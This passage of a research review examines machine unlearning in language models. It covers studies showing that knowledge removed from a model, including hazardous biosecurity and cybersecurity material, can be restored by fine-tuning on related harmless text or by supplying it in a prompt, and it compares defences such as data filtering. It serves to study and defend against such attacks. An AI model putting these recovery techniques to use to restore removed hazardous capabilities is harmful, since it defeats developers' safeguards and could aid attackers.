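Barez and colleagues cite two studies, one led by Jakub Łucki and the other by Shengyuan Hu, for the claim that retraining on unrelated data is enough to recover removed knowledge. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also cites Łucki's study for recovery after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Hu's study supports the claim much less, because its retraining data were harmless but mostly related to the forgotten subject.

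In Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, the main test on hazardous knowledge used Zephyr-7B after it had unlearned the biosecurity and cybersecurity texts. The team used public articles to generate general paragraphs about the subjects of 15 benchmark questions, without direct answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. GPT-4 then scored the model's replies to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after the fine-tuning. RMU held up better in one respect, because Hu and colleagues could not effectively get the model to complete sentences about the forgotten material, although its multiple-choice accuracy was easy to restore.

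They also ran a small experiment to test how closely the new text must be related to the old. They had a model memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, made it unlearn the lists, and then trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so that it never saw "Mark" during this training. If the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model still went back to producing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every trial. With three repetitions it did so in 23% of trials, and with one it never did. Other kinds of text worked far less well, with lists of women's names bringing the pair back in 20% of trials and gibberish in 9%.

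Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared kinds of retraining data more systematically. They used two small Llama models that had learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of those authors. They retrained each model on the retained authors, the forgotten authors, or both, and measured how much of the forgotten text they could extract, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference models in the table never learned about the forgotten authors.

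| Model | Before retraining | After retained data | After forgotten data | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, reference | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Llama 1B, gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Llama 1B, RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Llama 3B, reference | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3B, gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Llama 3B, RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

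The reference models are the control that the 2024 pruning experiment lacked. The same retraining taught them almost nothing, even when it included the forgotten authors, so the large rises in the other rows must come mostly from knowledge still in the weights.

Training on retained data alone revived much of the knowledge RMU had suppressed in the smaller model but little in the larger one. The larger model recovered just as much once the data also included the forgotten authors. After gradient ascent, retained data restored more knowledge than the forgotten text itself did, probably because gradient ascent had damaged the models' general ability to answer. The 1B model's score for general usefulness rose from 0.199 to 0.598 after training on retained data, and the hidden knowledge probably became visible again as that ability returned.

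These retained texts are somewhat related to the removed ones, since they are questions and answers in the same format about other invented authors. The models had also learned about all the authors through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found could make unlearning look more durable. Chen and colleagues ran one test on hazardous knowledge, with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. RMU lowered the model's cybersecurity accuracy only from 58.3% to 47.9%, and training on retained data raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the drop.

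Barez and colleagues are right that harmless data can restore hazardous knowledge, but calling that data "unrelated" is too strong as a general rule. How much knowledge returns depends on the unlearning method, the model and how close the new text is to the removed material. Even if the text must be related, a developer who publishes a model's weights is little safer, because harmless text about almost any dangerous subject is easy to find.

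### Why some changes come undone so easily

Loosely related text could undo unlearning if the unlearning had mostly changed features that many texts share. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found evidence for this in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked the directions, or components, along which the model's internal representations of the forget set varied. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in the minor components.

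For a simplified model, they derive how much of the change along component $k$ is undone after $T$ steps of retraining:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If retraining has undone 95% of the change along one component, it has undone only about 3% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

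Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) report a consistent result in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, which measures how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to different texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed it by 7.1% for hazardous texts, 6.0% for harmless texts from the same fields and 0.2% for general text. RMU seems to have affected biology and computing as a whole, with only a slightly larger effect on the hazardous material.

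Xiao and colleagues then applied the theory by removing the dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss. On Deeb and Roger's test with cybersecurity questions, this alone lowered RMU's accuracy after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Accuracy fell to 50.5% with CIR alone, an earlier technique that removes the dominant components from the weight updates, and to 43.3% with both methods. The best combination used a different unlearning loss and ended at 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Avoiding the dominant components seems to make unlearning last longer, but the new method made little difference without CIR.

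Chen and colleagues looked at individual weights instead. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight, so an edit to weights that respond mainly to forgotten content should survive training on anything else. They pruned such weights in the 1B model and could extract little of the forgotten text even after retraining on both kinds of data (0.201, compared with 0.742 for RMU). This pruning lasted far better than the 2024 experiment would suggest, but it lowered general usefulness to 0.494, against 0.596 for the reference model. A stronger version cut the Qwen model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

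The experiments so far are too short to show whether more retraining would eventually defeat even these methods. Taken literally, the formula implies that every component eventually recovers and that methods differ only in how quickly this happens. But Xiao and colleagues also argue that updates from different texts cancel out along the minor components, so even unlimited retraining might not rebuild them reliably. The experiments do show that longer retraining doesn't always recover more. Suslik and colleagues saw accuracy level off by the second pass through the data for RMU and CRISP, and in one of Hu and colleagues' tests on invented authors, recovery got worse after about 40 steps.

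## Why removing knowledge may not remove a dangerous capability

Barez and colleagues argue that even if no amount of retraining could reverse an unlearning method, a developer using it still couldn't control everything the model is able to do. Their examples come from chemistry, biology and computing, but the argument is easiest to follow with software vulnerabilities, the programming mistakes that let an outsider take over a program. A common one is the buffer overflow, in which a program copies a user's input into a block of memory without checking the input's length, and an input that is too long overwrites the adjacent memory. Overflows are studied both by security engineers who want to repair them and by attackers who want to break in.

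### Facts and capabilities

Barez and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between knowledge and capabilities. They describe knowledge as typically localised information, such as the fact that one version of a web server contains an overflow, whereas a capability combines many pieces of knowledge. To find an overflow in a program nobody has examined, a model must understand memory, the programming language and the mistakes programmers make, and it needs the same understanding to write ordinary code. Individual training records are therefore the easiest to remove. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder, and capabilities are hardest because nobody can trace them to particular examples.

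The difference between knowledge and capability is less clear in practice. The work on PISCES and EMBER found that even a single concept can be spread over many neurons and word embeddings. Some capabilities also depend on rare facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered training data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training text, unlike a tendency such as toxicity. If a dangerous task requires a few such facts, removing them could block it even though the model keeps every general skill involved.

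### Rebuilding the missing piece

A model may be able to reconstruct a dangerous capability from the harmless knowledge it keeps. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model reconstructing security exploits from basic programming concepts. If a developer removes every text about buffer overflows, the model still knows how programs arrange memory and what happens when they write past the end of a block. If it reasons well enough, it could work out how to exploit an overflow from those facts.

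They ran no experiments to test this, and they cite nothing for some of their strongest claims, such as that models may respond to the unlearning of chemical, biological or nuclear knowledge by developing "new synthesis pathways that are harder to detect". They also claim that models may develop compensatory behaviours that create new safety risks, but the 2024 pruning experiment they cite for this did not test safety.

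Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They made three open models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, one at a time, and then set programming problems that called for the missing algorithm. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, a model had to invent a method that found the shortest routes through a network within a time limit. The models could run code, and after each failure a copy of the same model gave feedback. Some attempts came with a hint, either a general idea or a step-by-step explanation. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level.

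| Unlearned model | Successful attempts: no hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint | Algorithms rebuilt at least once, of 20 (no hint / general / step-by-step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% | 10 / 13 / 20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 6 / 9 / 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% | 11 / 14 / 20 |

Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were rebuilt by at least one model. The models did better on simpler algorithms, rebuilding 11 of the 12 rated 2 or 3 on a programming site's difficulty scale and none of the six rated 4 to 7.

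The 11 successes may not all be real reinventions. The unlearning used questions about the algorithm rather than programming tasks, and it rewarded readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. A model could learn to avoid revealing an algorithm in its answers and still use it in code. Gemma rebuilt Dijkstra's algorithm in 88.3% of attempts, but after unlearning it had still revealed knowledge of the algorithm in about a quarter of the test questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent. The nine failures are better evidence of the models' limits, since the models couldn't rebuild those algorithms even with the help of any leftover memory. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion weights, so we can infer little from the failures about what the strongest current models could rebuild.

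Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied the related question of how much of a missing skill a model learns from the rest of its training data. They trained chess models on games without any checks. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the reply actually played above the other legal replies in 65–68% of games, almost as often as models with full training (68–71%).

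In a second experiment, the models received replies to check as input but were never trained to predict them. One such model gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. The most advanced versions learned to respond to check with less than 1% of the data a new model needed, or up to 7.5% if a short warm-up on other data is counted. An invented rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn as the real one, so the models weren't simply fast at learning anything.

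These models had most of the skill and lacked one small piece. The experiment suggests that a model that thoroughly understands memory and code may need very little text about overflows to learn how to exploit them. It doesn't show a model rebuilding a capability by reasoning alone, because these models still needed training data to supply the missing piece.

### The same knowledge for defender and attacker

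Deleting a model's knowledge of buffer overflows takes it away from both the engineer who wants to repair a server and the attacker who wants to break into it. Barez and colleagues conclude that dual-use knowledge needs access controls that depend on context.

A developer who runs the model as a service can fairly easily limit dual-use knowledge to trusted users. It could offer the full model to vetted security teams and an unlearned one to everybody else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving dual-use knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database that the model can access only when working for a trusted user. Neither approach helps once the weights are public, because every user then has the same model and can add any documents they like.

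The balance of benefit and harm also varies by subject. Programmers routinely learn about overflows so that they can avoid them, but few people need detailed instructions for making a virus more transmissible. The dual-use objection is therefore much stronger against removing knowledge of overflows than against removing those instructions.

### What a passed test leaves open

A model that can no longer answer questions about known overflows might still find a new one. Barez and colleagues therefore want tests to check whether a model can reconstruct the removed content indirectly, as well as whether it still has that content.

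Even a simple fact can be inferred from related facts after it is removed. A model that has forgotten who a woman's uncle is may still know who her mother is and who her mother's brother is. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "deep unlearning" for removal that leaves no facts from which the target follows. Two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, don't check whether such facts remain, according to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026). *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests for this with questions that reach a removed fact through several steps. Across six unlearning methods and three models, removed knowledge could leak this way, and multi-step questions sometimes recovered it more easily than direct ones.

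Unlearning can also suppress sensitive content in a model's final answers but leave it in the reasoning the model writes first, as *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found.

Tests can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the standard biosecurity questions, well above chance. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

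Barez and colleagues reasonably call for better tests, but they want assurance that nobody can recover the knowledge, even in new contexts or under attack. No finite test could confirm that for any safeguard, since a failed attack never rules out a better one. A developer can more usefully measure how much data, money and skill a serious attacker would need.

### Damage, repeated requests and blind spots

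Evidence from reasoning models suggests that removing knowledge harms other abilities. When Zhao and colleagues made Gemma unlearn a single algorithm, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to an average of 68.0%. The score fell furthest, to 45.6%, when Gemma unlearned a method for reversing a transform used in data compression. The Qwen thinking model lost only about four points on average, so the damage depends heavily on the model. *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that all the weight-changing methods tested weakened reasoning in models that process images as well as text.

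Damage can build up when removal requests arrive one after another, because each removal starts from a model that the last one weakened. If every removal reduced performance by 1%, fifty would leave about 61% of the original performance. A developer who keeps the original weights can avoid this by starting from them again and removing everything at once. But Jang and colleagues found that models forgot text better in several batches, so this could make the removal less effective.

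Barez and colleagues also warn that removing knowledge may leave blind spots. A coding model that can't recognise an overflow may write one into a customer's program. For this claim they cite work led by Shayne Longpre, which found that models were worse at recognising toxic language when they had seen less of it in training.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that a model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its training data. They hid medical words from a 1.8-billion-parameter model throughout its training, then taught it to refuse health questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. They suggest that the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. When they removed whole medical documents instead, the model refused ordinary requests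 almost as often as medical ones.

However, their filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a model that had never learned about software security might refuse questions about hacking but fail to notice an overflow in its own code, so it would still have the blind spot that Barez and colleagues describe.

### Removing data, concepts and capabilities

Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning suits data removal better than capability control and can be only one component of safety. They call privacy and legal compliance its "most viable application". They note that even there, the law treats data as either deleted or not, while current tests can give only a probability that it was deleted.

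Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, express much of this difference formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $S$ the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ every training example of the concept that $S$ illustrates. If $A$ is the training procedure, the two goals are

$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus S), \qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}).$$

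Suppose the training data contain 1,000 reports on buffer overflows and the developer has found 100 of them. Perfect untraining, which Xu and colleagues call exact unlearning, gives a model equivalent to one trained without those 100. This is what a privacy request calls for, but the model would still know a great deal about overflows from the other 900 reports. Removing dangerous knowledge calls for unlearning in a narrower sense, which, if perfect, gives a model equivalent to one that saw none of the 1,000 reports, even though the developer supplied only 100.

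A method designed for one goal may fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when the developer had identified only some of the corrupted examples. Passing a test for one goal also doesn't show that a method met the other. A common privacy test checks whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the training data. The model in the example could pass this test for the 100 removed reports and still retain everything it learned from the other 900.

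Their definition leaves out general capabilities, for which there may be no natural $S^{\text{full}}$. The argument of Barez and colleagues is strongest here. Nobody can say which documents to leave out to produce a model that can program but can't find vulnerabilities, so there is no ideal model to compare an unlearned model with. For a bounded subject such as buffer overflows, the ideal model can at least be defined. Much of the knowledge that developers want to remove belongs to this middle category, so a choice between data removal and capability control is too coarse.

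### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Even perfect removal has a gap, according to Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*. Language models can learn a new task from a description in the prompt, so a user can hand back what the developer took out. In their example, a developer removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows what a cat is, and it needs "big" and "striped" to describe zebras. A user then writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If $M$ is the original model and $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one, the user looks for a prompt such that

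$$M(x) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + x)$$

for questions $x$ about the removed subject. This can work even on a model that never trained on the subject, and Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter what goes into a model and what comes out.

The argument is conceptual, and its practical importance depends on how much information the user must supply. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger. In the experiment with unlearned algorithms, a general hint raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate by less than nine percentage points, while a step-by-step explanation raised it by more than 42. Someone who can write that explanation already knows the method and mainly gains help writing the code. That help may still matter to an attacker who has read about overflows but can't write working code.

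### Never teaching the knowledge

Developers can avoid some of these problems by keeping the knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* is the largest detailed test of this idea discussed here. It was written by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Three of them, Stephen Casper, Robert Kirk and Yarin Gal, also co-wrote the 2025 position paper.

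O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They built a list of terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8–9% of the total. In the last phase of training, a milder version restored some documents that a small classifier had labelled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers observed no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

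The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how an already trained model processes harmful text.

The filtered models still did well when the team put a paper's abstract in the prompt and asked about its contents, as Shumailov and colleagues had predicted. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied relevant information.

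In *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), an account of the study by Christ Church, an Oxford college, Casper says the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper is more cautious. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The hazardous-knowledge benchmark and its texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. The best answer to Barez and colleagues' argument as a whole is that a safeguard that a well-funded laboratory could defeat may still stop someone with little money or expertise.

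Later studies disagree about how much protection filtering training data gives. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained without medical words predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

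Filtering looks much weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). A model with one billion weights, trained without the most heavily medical documents, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Much of the difference between this figure and the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* probably comes from how the two papers measured recovery. *DETER* tested how well the model predicted medical text, which can improve as the model learns vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* used factual questions.

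Glarou and Jaggi got better protection by combining filtering with unlearning. Once every 50 training steps, they took a step of gradient ascent on medical documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but it also lost slightly more of its knowledge of biology. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text it was originally trained on.

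Better general training may also make withheld knowledge easier to add later. Marosi and Antal found this in chess, web text and chemical notation. They also largely filtered the programming language Rust out of the training data of a model with seven billion weights, which then learned Rust from a small fraction of the usual data. As models improved, the filtered ones fell further behind on the withheld skill but needed less data to catch up. Filtering would therefore work best for knowledge that is hard to find in writing. It would do little to keep knowledge of buffer overflows from an attacker, since textbooks explain them.

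O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most leading laboratories used "basic" filtering. Without more precise details, outsiders can't tell whether a model never learned a dangerous subject or only learned to refuse questions about it.
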